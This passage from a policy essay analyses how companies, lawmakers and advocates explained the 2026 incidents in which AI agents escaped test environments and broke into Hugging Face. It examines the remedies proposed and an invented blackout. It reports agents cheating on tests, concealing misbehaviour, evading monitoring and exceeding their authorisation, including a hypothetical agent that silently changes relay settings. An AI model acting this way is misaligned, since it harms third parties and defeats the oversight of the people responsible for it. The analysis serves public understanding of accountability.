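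Critics of the word, including the FrameWorks Institute, object that it blames the software and hides the decisions of the people who built it. OpenAI's August account describes several such decisions. People at OpenAI chose the rewards that taught the models to cheat, ran the tests without monitoring, and restarted them after an incident they had not fully understood. *What happened*, an essay on Substack, adds that media reports suggest somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to an incident like this. If investigators confirmed the reports, the case would look less like carelessness and more like knowingly accepting a risk, which is what Ford's critics accused the company of doing with the Pinto.

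Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that anyone who describes the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point. It accepts that there is something in the reasons people gave for playing the event down. These included that OpenAI had turned off some of the guardrails and had perhaps botched the test environment, and that AI systems had been cheating on tests for years. But faults in the guardrails and test environment would explain only how the AI got out, not why it then attacked others.

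Some observers went further and saw an early loss of control. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot, and possibly the last one we will get. Her strongest evidence is that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected and stopped the attack on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face, and by then the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

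The reply is that nobody lost control permanently. OpenAI shut the agents down, and even at their worst the agents were trying to pass a test. Anthropic makes the same argument about Claude, which it says never pursued a goal of its own or worked with other agents. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and others argued over tactics or got in each other's way. OpenAI takes a middle position, saying that models like these now "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Whether the July break-ins were such an incident depends on whether a loss of control that ends after a week counts.

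Others call the events ordinary security failures. A company that runs untrusted programs on its network is supposed to isolate them, monitor them and act on alarms, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted gaps in these safeguards. But OpenAI had tested its environment, and the agents got out through several previously unknown flaws. The AISI case is stronger evidence against this explanation, because the institute had opened the connection itself. Security failures explain only how a model was able to do harm, and Anthropic itself concluded that Claude should behave properly even when other defences fail.

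People who disagree about the cause are mostly answering different questions. Those who point to misalignment are explaining why the agents tried to break in, those who point to security are explaining why they could, and those who point to engineering decisions are explaining why nobody had prevented either. Each answer also suggests putting different people in charge of the repair.

### The accounts in Stone's terms

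| Account | Cause it gives | Nearest type | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21 | Very capable models pursued a narrow goal through an unknown flaw | Accidental, close to an unforeseen side effect | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI, August 26 | Training reinforced cheating, safeguards were off, warnings went astray | Inadvertent, with several causes together | OpenAI, then the whole industry |
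| Anthropic, July 30; Meta and Google | The test environment was misconfigured | Inadvertent: carelessness | The developer and, where there was one, its outside tester |
| Anthropic, September 9 | The same mistake, plus biased and reckless reasoning by the model | Inadvertent for the company; no clear type for the model | Mainly Anthropic |
| METR and Redwood | Agents with impossible tasks cooperated to cheat | Purposeful action by software, which the table does not cover | Left open |
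| Critics of "rogue" | People chose how to train, test and release the models | Inadvertent, close to intent | The developers |
| Early loss of control | Models acted on plans that nobody had chosen | Accidental in Stone's terms | Developers, and governments that should act |
| Ordinary security failure | Poor isolation and monitoring | Inadvertent: carelessness | Whoever ran the tests |

Stone classed runaway machines as accidents, but that category fits loss of control badly, because people who warn of it want somebody to act. They describe a machine running wild, but they blame the decision to build and run it without being able to stop it, which makes the cause at least inadvertent. Critics of the word "rogue" worry that the public will hear about the machine but not about that decision.

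Most of the accounts fall into the inadvertent category, which, as with the Pinto, leaves open what the company knew. That is the main question for OpenAI, and the answer will probably depend on what the team that saw the agent in late May told its managers.

### A company that called its own failure grave

Stone expected accused parties to prefer the accident story and to admit carelessness last. Anthropic partly followed that order. Its three accounts resemble Hood's staged retreat, except that Anthropic apparently retreated because of its own further research. OpenAI did not begin by denying that the event was serious. It called the incident unprecedented on the first day and said in August that the incident should never have occurred.

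One explanation is that OpenAI had little choice but to disclose. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so the source might well have come out anyway. This explains why OpenAI disclosed, but not the tone it used. Anthropic also disclosed its incidents, in much calmer language, even though most of its victims had noticed nothing.

A more cynical explanation is that the grave version makes the product look good. Security teams might pay for a model that can break into a well-defended company, and in the July post OpenAI invited defenders to apply for access to its cyber tools. This explanation is plausible for July but fits the August account badly, because the long list of missed signs and absent monitors makes the company look careless and could put off customers.

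Calling the break-in a "warning shot" also spreads the responsibility. OpenAI described it as a warning "for us and for the world" and added that other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. If every developer faces the danger, the natural response is a rule for the whole industry, and OpenAI appears as the first company to meet the problem instead of the one that caused it. The phrase also shifts attention from this incident to the next one. The claim may still be true. *What happened*, which was written outside the company, interprets the break-in the same way and urges policymakers to treat it as part of a trend.

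OpenAI's admission may have been sincere. The company locked away the main model, paused part of its training and held back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. Expensive actions are better evidence of sincerity than strong words, although a company that expected lawsuits and new laws would have had reason to do much the same. We can't tell from the evidence which of these motives OpenAI had, and it may have had several. The admission was probably easier to make because there was no user to blame.

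In July, OpenAI described the danger as serious but said little about its own conduct. Its August account treated both as serious, but the most widely repeated phrase, "warning shot", was about the danger. ITPro repeated it in its summary of the lessons, while Axios, reporting on the same documents, opened with the warnings OpenAI had missed. ITPro's readers would come away worried about AI agents in general, while Axios's readers would want to know who at OpenAI had been told.

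## Which remedies followed the break-ins of 2026, and what cause does each assume?

By mid-November 2026, readers worried about AI agents in general could support a White House accord or a call for all developers to pace their work together. Readers who wanted to know which managers at OpenAI had heard the warnings could support two lawsuits or a Senate bill that threatens executives with prison. Few of these remedies have legal force yet. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, notes that no federal statute yet covers liability for AI agents. It is therefore too early to know which remedy a government will choose, but every proposal already assumes something about the cause.

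### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits *intentionally* entering a computer without authorisation. If a company's agent breaks into someone else's server without the company's staff knowing, the company has probably not entered that server intentionally.

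The bill would lower the standard for operators and developers of AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

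"Knew" covers conduct like Ford's calculation, and "had reason to know" arguably covers conduct like the doctor's mistake in the Baby P case. The bill would hold developers responsible for both, as participants in the bank experiments held people responsible for both. OpenAI could hardly have claimed ignorance in July, because it was running ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack.

Descriptions of the bill differ on two points. Before the announcement, Hawley described criminal charges only for companies that know what their agents can do, which is narrower than MeriTalk's summary. He also wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", while the summary describes the agent as recklessly causing the damage. Under Hawley's wording, a court would ask how carefully the travel agency had set up its assistant. Under the summary's wording, it might have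 to ask whether the assistant itself had been reckless, which is how Anthropic described its own model.

Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". In the theory, prison is a remedy for intentional harm, yet nobody claims that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The threat still has a practical purpose, since a fine might cost an executive nothing personally. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

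### The Senate hearing of September 30

Hawley had previewed the bill the day before at a hearing of the Senate disaster management subcommittee he chairs. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", but he argued much as critics of the word "rogue" do. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said of the agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a product crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation the previous Friday.

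Hawley's slogan was "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, this is strict liability, under which a maker pays for the damage however careful it was. Under his bill, however, a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. After a catastrophe, a developer that had tested its model thoroughly and still missed the danger would therefore have to pay under strict liability but not under the bill.

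Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability to the senators for cases in which agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said that criminal statutes usually depend on proving a human's intent, and that negligence and product-liability claims under existing state law would produce years of confusing cases. Of the remedies discussed that day, strict liability assumes the least about cause. A victim would have to show that the agent did the harm, but not what the company knew, which is usually the hardest part to prove. The July attack might not meet Ohm's conditions, because it took credentials and private data and hurt nobody.

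The other witnesses mostly recommended more of what their own organisations do. Marius Hobbhahn, whose Apollo Research evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, wanted compulsory independent evaluations during training, testing and use. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, asked for better sharing of information about attacks. These proposals fit Kingdon's description of solutions that were ready before the problem arrived. That doesn't make them wrong, since people who spend years on a problem tend to have proposals for it.

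Several Republicans on the subcommittee objected to regulation because they did not want the United States to fall behind China. This objection does not depend on what caused the break-ins, so no evidence about OpenAI's conduct would answer it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

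### Two bills in the House

Members of the House of Representatives had acted sooner. By July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

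This bill assumes the cause was loss of control. The sponsors had probably started work on it before they heard of the attack, because two days is very little time to write a bill. It also fits the July events imperfectly. OpenAI was able to shut its agents down but noticed them late, and an off switch helps only a company that knows something is wrong.

In September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for securing agents. This assumes the break-ins were ordinary security failures that organisations can prevent with better guidance. Despite its title, the bill has little to do with agents that have plans of their own.

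### A lawsuit by a group that was not a victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not going to sue. Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face earlier that month, and Whitmer said he decided that somebody else should act.

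LASST's complaint relies on California laws that settled much of the question of cause before the break-ins happened. The state's computer crime law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system "or causes" someone or something else to do so. Another law, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm", which rules out the runaway-machine story in these cases.

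The second law removes only that defence. LASST would presumably still have to prove that OpenAI acted *knowingly*, and OpenAI can say it did not learn of the attack until days later. LASST's best answer is probably that OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to LASST's complaint, agents had reached the internet by May 26 and taken administrator control of an internal software tool a month later. OpenAI took that tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. These facts show that OpenAI could have known agents were getting out, but not that it knew they were entering Hugging Face.

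LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's systems without authorisation, either directly or through its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Like the law, the order would cover only knowing intrusions. It might not have prevented the July attack, though after that attack OpenAI would find it harder to say it had not known what its agents might do. LASST also wants changes to OpenAI's development practices, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It is not asking for damages.

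The group may not have the right to sue. It says that, as far as it knows, it was not hacked, but that its staff lost dozens of hours of other work to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". Whitmer accepts that the same law would apply to other companies' break-ins.

### California's lawsuit

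California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accused the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment despite knowing the models were dangerous.

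Bonta went beyond arguing that the attack was foreseeable, the point on which Boin and colleagues found leaders most vulnerable. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In Brändström and Kuipers's terms, he presented the attack as a symptom of a lasting problem and held responsible the people who set the company's priorities rather than the engineers who ran the test.

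The first of the state's two legal claims is that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about safety. Bonta writes that OpenAI's models cheat, ignore instructions and conceal their misbehaviour. He uses this misalignment as evidence that the company's promises were deceptive, and so accuses the people who vouched for the software.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and this argument resembles Judge Hand's test for negligence. OpenAI could have learned the same things from its tests with its monitors running, which weakens a possible defense that developers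 have to test models without safeguards to learn how dangerous they are.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed attacks. The state seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If 80 cases each counted as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000 together, a trivial sum for the company. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more.

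OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a longer statement in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, he listed the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He also said the company wanted "practical safety standards for the entire industry".

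The reply is partly right, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed break-ins by their own models. This supports the account that something about building these systems causes the problem, which makes a rule for every developer the natural remedy. But OpenAI itself chose not to run its existing monitors, and it chose to restart the tests in July. Pointing to other companies with the same problem is also a weak defence against a charge of negligence, because they may all have been negligent. OpenAI could reasonably complain if it were the only one punished, but that would not clear it of the charge.

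A better argument for OpenAI is that both lawsuits rely heavily on reports it published or allowed, and a company that had published less would have been harder to sue. The state replies that OpenAI has not been open enough, and accuses it of stonewalling the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on any of this.

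Both sides have compared AI with cars. OpenAI's leaders have written that society made cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. This comparison gives much of the responsibility for safety to whoever maintains the roads and enforces the law. Bonta argues that, without proper safeguards, nobody should build or test a car or toy that can hurt people. His comparison makes the manufacturer responsible, as Nader wanted.

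### The White House accord

On September 29 the White House announced that executives of major AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord. According to Roll Call, it states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and that companies should adopt "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said at the hearing the next day that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

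The accord assumes that the break-ins came from weak internal controls at companies that want to do better. Anthropic's first explanation, a misunderstanding with its outside tester, fits this assumption quite well. OpenAI's account fits it less well, because OpenAI had a control that would probably have worked and did not use it. An auditor might have noticed that, but under a voluntary accord the company would still decide whether to stop the tests.

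Schneider and Ingram's theory explains the choice of policy instrument better than the assumed cause does. They expect politicians to trust an advantaged group to regulate itself before trying anything harsher, and the AI companies fit that description because they bring in a lot of money. The *Los Angeles Times* cites a report that the AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued anyway, so money was not decisive everywhere.

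### Calls to pace development together

Some developers have asked for more than an accord. In August Altman wrote that "the entire field will have to coordinate on shared safety standards", and that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate.

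These proposals assume that competition is the cause. If each company expects its rivals to cut corners, each risks falling behind if it is careful alone, so the remedy is for all of them to be careful together. Stone would call this a complex cause of the institutional kind. Bonta also traces the break-ins to haste, but he attributes the haste to one company's culture, while the developers attribute it to the market they all compete in.

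Rival companies that agree to hold back their products could face collusion charges, so a joint slowdown might need an antitrust exemption. Hawley opposed one at the hearing, saying, "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations." He also complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

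Stone noticed that a causal story can give particular people the authority to fix a problem, and this one would give it to the companies that had the break-ins. Hawley's suspicion is therefore reasonable, though it doesn't answer the argument about competition. That argument is partly answered by the fact that OpenAI paused some training without waiting for anyone else, so competition evidently leaves a company some room to be careful by itself. It is harder to say whether a company would do so without a recent scandal.

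### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Developers have also been changing their terms of sale, which needs no vote in Congress and is probably the only remedy on the list that already binds people. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, one of the largest providers, which it does not name, has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The firm advises such customers, so it has some reason to stress their legal risk.

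The contract terms assume that the deployer caused the harm by giving the agent too much access or too little supervision. That could well be true of the travel agency that gave its assistant access to a file of passwords, but it cannot explain the summer's test break-ins, which involved no customers. The contracts are an example of what Hood described, a defence prepared before the next event.

These contract terms also have limited effect. They can settle who pays between the laboratory and the agency, but the stranger who lost his airline seat agreed to neither one's terms, so he can normally still sue both. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a developer would have its own duty to provide safeguards, whatever its customers had agreed to. The agency is exposed too, because courts have been unsympathetic to businesses that blame their software. Dickinson Wright cites the Canadian tribunal that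 held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a passenger.

### The misuse account

In all of these cases the agent chose to commit the crime. The misuse account rests on different evidence. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that chatbots had produced attack plans on request. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, has announced hearings.

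The theory pairs intent with punishment, but there is no culprit to punish when the finding is about what chatbots will do. The finding directs attention to the developers, because they decide which requests a chatbot refuses. Regulators were in a similar position after the Tylenol murders. The report also makes it harder for a developer whose chatbot later helps a real attacker to say that nobody had warned it.

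Developers are now often sued even when the attacker is known. Scripps News reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI, claiming that its chatbot harms children and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued in June and wants to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". British Columbia is suing over a school shooting that it says OpenAI could have prevented by telling the police about the killer's use of ChatGPT. The bank experiments suggest that the public would support pursuing both the attacker and the developer, and a company can pay damages that a gunman can't.

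Gaudette told the senators about a third possible target. An attacker used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system tried thousands of passwords but failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Small utilities often lack the staff to do even that, so one remedy for misuse is to pay for better security at the places people might attack. This would work just as well against an agent acting on its own.

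The accounts differ on which safeguards matter. A sealed test environment would have stopped most of the break-ins, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving someone a plan. Better refusals would help with that and, judging by OpenAI's later experiment, might also have helped in July. But a rule about what customers can get from a model would also have to cover the developer's own tests, where OpenAI and Anthropic had switched refusals off.

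### Remedies and their assumed causes

| Remedy | Target | Assumed cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Negligence, or a risk they knew about |
| Strict liability, as Ohm proposed | Developers | The agent did the harm, whoever was careless |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most advanced systems | Loss of control |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organisations that use agents | Poor security |
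| LASST's injunction | OpenAI | Knowing access to other people's systems through software |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | A company culture that made the attack foreseeable |
| White House accord | The companies that signed it | Weak internal controls |
| Calls to pace development | All leading developers | Competition between them |
| "Solely responsible" contracts | Business customers | The customer's own mistakes |
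| Response to the GAO's findings, still undecided | Probably developers | A person's intent, with a chatbot's help |

The theory's pairing of causes with remedies holds best for negligence and liability. Bonta and the sponsors of the Senate bill say that companies were careless, and they want carelessness to cost those companies money. The pairing also holds for competition and joint rules. None of the remedies offers relief or insurance, which would suit an accident.

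The remedies do not always follow from the assumed cause. Murphy wants prison terms for a harm that he does not claim anyone intended. The same break-ins led the White House to ask for promises in the accord and California to ask for penalties. Differences over the cause are part of the reason, but so is Trump's general opposition to regulation, which he held before July.

Some remedies also predate the cause they now address. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. On September 28, after the break-ins, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Florida was now using the same lawsuit to address a second problem, much as trains and buses were proposed for one problem and then another in Kingdon's account.

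Misalignment is the cause that the remedies address least. OpenAI traced some of the agents' cheating to training runs that had reinforced it, which is the most specific explanation anyone has given for why the agents attacked at all. Yet most of the remedies deal with who pays, who audits or who can shut a model down, and leave the developer to work out how to train a model that behaves. Hobbhahn came closest to addressing the training itself when he asked for independent evaluators to be present during it.

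## What would developers, deployers and advocates say after an AI catastrophe?

Nobody died in the AI break-ins of 2026, and in most of them the developer had no customer to argue with. A catastrophe in ordinary commercial use would involve many victims, and the developer and its customer would both have a lot of money at stake.

Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) knew of no widely publicised disaster caused by AI when they wrote *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*. One of their hypothetical examples is a malfunctioning AI system that controls a power plant. This section's example is also hypothetical, but the danger comes from a much more ordinary job.

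### An invented blackout

Imagine a power company with 3,000 overdue work orders for its protective relays, the devices that cut off a power line when they detect a fault. The company uses a developer's AI agent to clear the backlog by checking records, scheduling repairs and closing any orders that don't need a visit. Many of the orders concern relays that keep raising false alarms. The agent finds that it can stop these alarms by raising the level at which a relay reacts. Nobody asked it to change settings, but the login the company gave it allows this. In one week it changes the settings on 90 relays and closes their orders. A supervisor approves the closures in batches of 50, on a screen that doesn't show the settings.

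Ten days later an ice storm brings down a line. The relays that should have isolated the line react too late, the fault wrecks several large transformers, and the failure spreads. The blackout lasts three days and kills 200 people. Some die of cold, some of fumes from generators they ran indoors, and some because their medical equipment stopped.

All of this is invented, and what the parties would say about it is inferred from real contracts, company policies and the events of 2026.

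### What the developer could say

The developer's most obvious account is that its customer, the power company, set the agent up badly, with less care than a careful company would take with a new employee. The power company gave a scheduling assistant a login that could change safety settings, which the job didn't require, and then had one person approve the results without seeing them.

Developers have already written rules that support this account. OpenAI bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review, and has a similar rule for users of its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* forbids actions that could compromise critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added controls for when its Claude models take physical actions by themselves. According to Business Today's *Anthropic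 tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, operators of potentially dangerous equipment must be able to monitor and stop it, and it must stay safe if Claude disconnects. Lawyers could dispute whether these controls cover a relay whose settings an agent edits through an office login.

A developer would also have a financial reason to show that the power company broke the developer's rules. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer that violates the usage policy must defend Anthropic against other people's claims about that use and pay any judgment. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* contains a similar clause, though the current terms may differ. A developer that proved a violation could try to pass the families' claims on to the power company.

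The weakest premise is that the power company should have known what the agent would do with the login. In Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, says that much of what we call agent autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". This supports the developer, since the power company's instructions were incomplete. But nobody can write complete instructions, and the developer sold the agent as able to cope with gaps.

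The developer could instead say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. If it had run the agent through 10,000 simulated maintenance jobs and the agent had never touched a safety setting, the blackout would look like one of Stone's accidents, or at worst an unforeseen side effect.

Whether a developer can call an agent's behaviour unforeseeable depends on how people describe it. Perhaps nobody had imagined an agent silencing an alarm by making a relay less sensitive. But the UK's AI Security Institute had already recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%, and some of those agents had been stuck on tasks that were difficult or impossible as set. An OpenAI manager told Live Science that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation. After 2026, a developer could plausibly say that nobody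 could have foreseen the change to the relay, but it would struggle to say the same about agents exceeding their instructions when they get stuck.

Finally, the developer could blame competition. It could say that it had wanted six more months of testing, but two rivals were already selling agents to power companies. Waiting alone would have lost it those customers without making anyone safer, it could argue, so only rules that bind every developer could have prevented the deaths. Some evidence supports this kind of pressure. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

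A developer that says its rivals forced it to release the agent early is admitting that it knew the agent needed more testing. It would therefore probably make this argument in its chief executive's speeches but not in court.

### What the power company could say

The power company could say that the scheduling assistant it bought was a defective product because it weakened the company's safety equipment, and that the company had no way to inspect how the developer had trained the model. Courts are becoming more receptive to such claims. Dickinson Wright reports that in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed.

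The developer's contract may also fit agents badly. Anthropic makes its business customers responsible for evaluating the model's outputs "before using or sharing" them, but an agent that changes a relay acts on its own output, so the customer has no chance to evaluate it first. Anthropic's terms for individual consumers are more explicit and make users responsible for the agent's actions as well as for what they type.

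This account might persuade a court that the developer should share the cost, but it is much less likely to clear the power company. American legal doctrine generally treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that the tribunal in the Air Canada case treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Correct information elsewhere on the site did not excuse the airline. The people who died were the power company's customers, and their families would expect it to take responsibility for whatever it had connected to the grid.

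The power company could also admit that any agent can go wrong, but complain that the developer had hidden this one's particular fault. This resembles the pilots' case against Boeing, which had left MCAS out of their manual. The power company would need a document showing that the developer knew its agents changed settings when they were stuck, and a product manual that didn't mention it. In its older terms, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* suggests that good industry practice might include documenting known limitations for users. It also suggests starting with tightly restricted agents on clearly defined tasks, which would count against both companies here. The weakest part of the power company's argument is its claim that it didn't know, because anyone who followed the news in 2026 had read about agents exceeding their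 instructions.

The contract also gives the power company a reason to make its accusation as serious as possible. Reworked reports that the major providers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If the power company had paid $2 million in that time, it could normally recover no more than that, whatever the blackout cost it. The cap in OpenAI's older terms did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms list no such exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law allows. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that customers will allege gross negligence to get past such caps, and claim that false promises led them to sign. The power company might therefore accuse the developer of something close to intent, even if its own engineers think the developer made an honest mistake.

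### What advocates could say

Advocates would disagree with one another at least as much as the two companies did.

Some would blame the capability of the most advanced, or frontier, models. They would argue that an older program with the same login would have done nothing, because it could not have worked out that a less sensitive relay would stop the alarm. The agent was dangerous because it could find a route nobody had thought of, and developers are competing to make models better at that. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* similarly suggests that the law can handle many of agents' mistakes, but that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control". Others would reply that the agent's trick was not very clever, and that the transformers would have failed just the same if a careless contractor or a faulty script had changed the 90 settings.

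Others would blame corporate negligence. Engineers have known for decades that a program should have only the access its job requires and that somebody should check any change to safety equipment. Both companies skipped cheap precautions, and 200 people died. People making this argument would need documents showing what managers knew and what the precautions would have cost. Their weakest premise is that the precautions would have worked. A tired supervisor might have approved the changes even if the screen had shown them. The AI Agent Accountability Act might not help them, because the bill concerns hacking and this agent used a login it had been given.

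A third group would say that a power grid ought to survive 90 wrong settings. Pouresmaeil and colleagues describe a school of thought in which a hazard becomes a disaster only when it strikes a vulnerable society, and plenty of evidence supports that view. After a winter storm cut off power in Texas for days in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, with no AI agent involved. After an AI catastrophe, this group would say the real failures were the backlog and the lack of spare transformers and of batteries for people who depended on medical equipment at home.

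The infrastructure account has also won before. Pouresmaeil and colleagues classify the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada as technological. A joint American and Canadian inquiry blamed factors including a failed alarm system in an Ohio power company's control room and overgrown trees, and Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory in 2005. But in the invented case, the developer and its critics could both reply that the same grid had come through earlier ice storms while its relays worked.

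The last group would warn against overreaction and point out that technicians also set relays wrongly. If technicians made a dangerous mistake on 4% of orders, they would make 120 mistakes on 3,000 orders, more than the agent's 90, and banning agents would leave the backlog in place. Scott Cadzow, who chairs a European standards committee on securing AI, told Live Science that the 2026 incidents don't "change anything" for security experts. He meant that they had been raising the alarm for years, but somebody could easily use the remark to argue against new laws. The comparison with technicians is weak because it considers only the number of mistakes. The technicians' 120 mistakes would be of different kinds and spread over years, and colleagues would find some of them in time. The agent made the same mistake 90 times in a week, so all 90 relays were wrong on the night of the storm.

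| Account | Nearest of Stone's types | Blamed | Evidence needed | Remedy | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer:** bad configuration | Inadvertent (carelessness) | Power company | Login permissions, approval records | Duties and training for deployers | The company could have predicted how the agent would use the login |
| **Developer:** unforeseeable behaviour | Accidental | Nobody | Thorough tests that found nothing | Relief for victims, a repair to the model | Earlier incidents were a different kind of behaviour |
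| **Developer:** competitive race | Complex (institutional) | The whole industry, and governments | Internal debates over release dates | Common rules for all developers | The developer could not have waited alone |
| **Power company:** defective product | Inadvertent | Developer | The same behaviour at other customers | Product liability | The power company used the agent properly |
| **Power company:** undisclosed limits | Inadvertent, or intentional if concealed | Developer | Internal reports missing from the manual | Compulsory disclosure, damages | The company didn't know that agents overstep |
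| **Advocates:** frontier capability | Inadvertent, sometimes complex | Leading developers | More overstepping as models improve | Licences, limits or a pause | A simpler program could not have done this |
| **Advocates:** corporate negligence | Inadvertent, close to intent | Either company, or both | What managers knew, and the cost of precautions | Liability, prosecution | The precautions would have worked |
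| **Advocates:** weak infrastructure | Complex | Power company, regulators, legislators | Maintenance budgets, earlier blackouts | Spare equipment, backup power, stricter grid standards | The grid would have failed without the agent |
| **Advocates:** overreaction | Accidental | Nobody, or those calling for bans | Error rates of agents and technicians | Existing rules, a limited repair | Average error rates measure the danger |

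### Why interests do not settle the account

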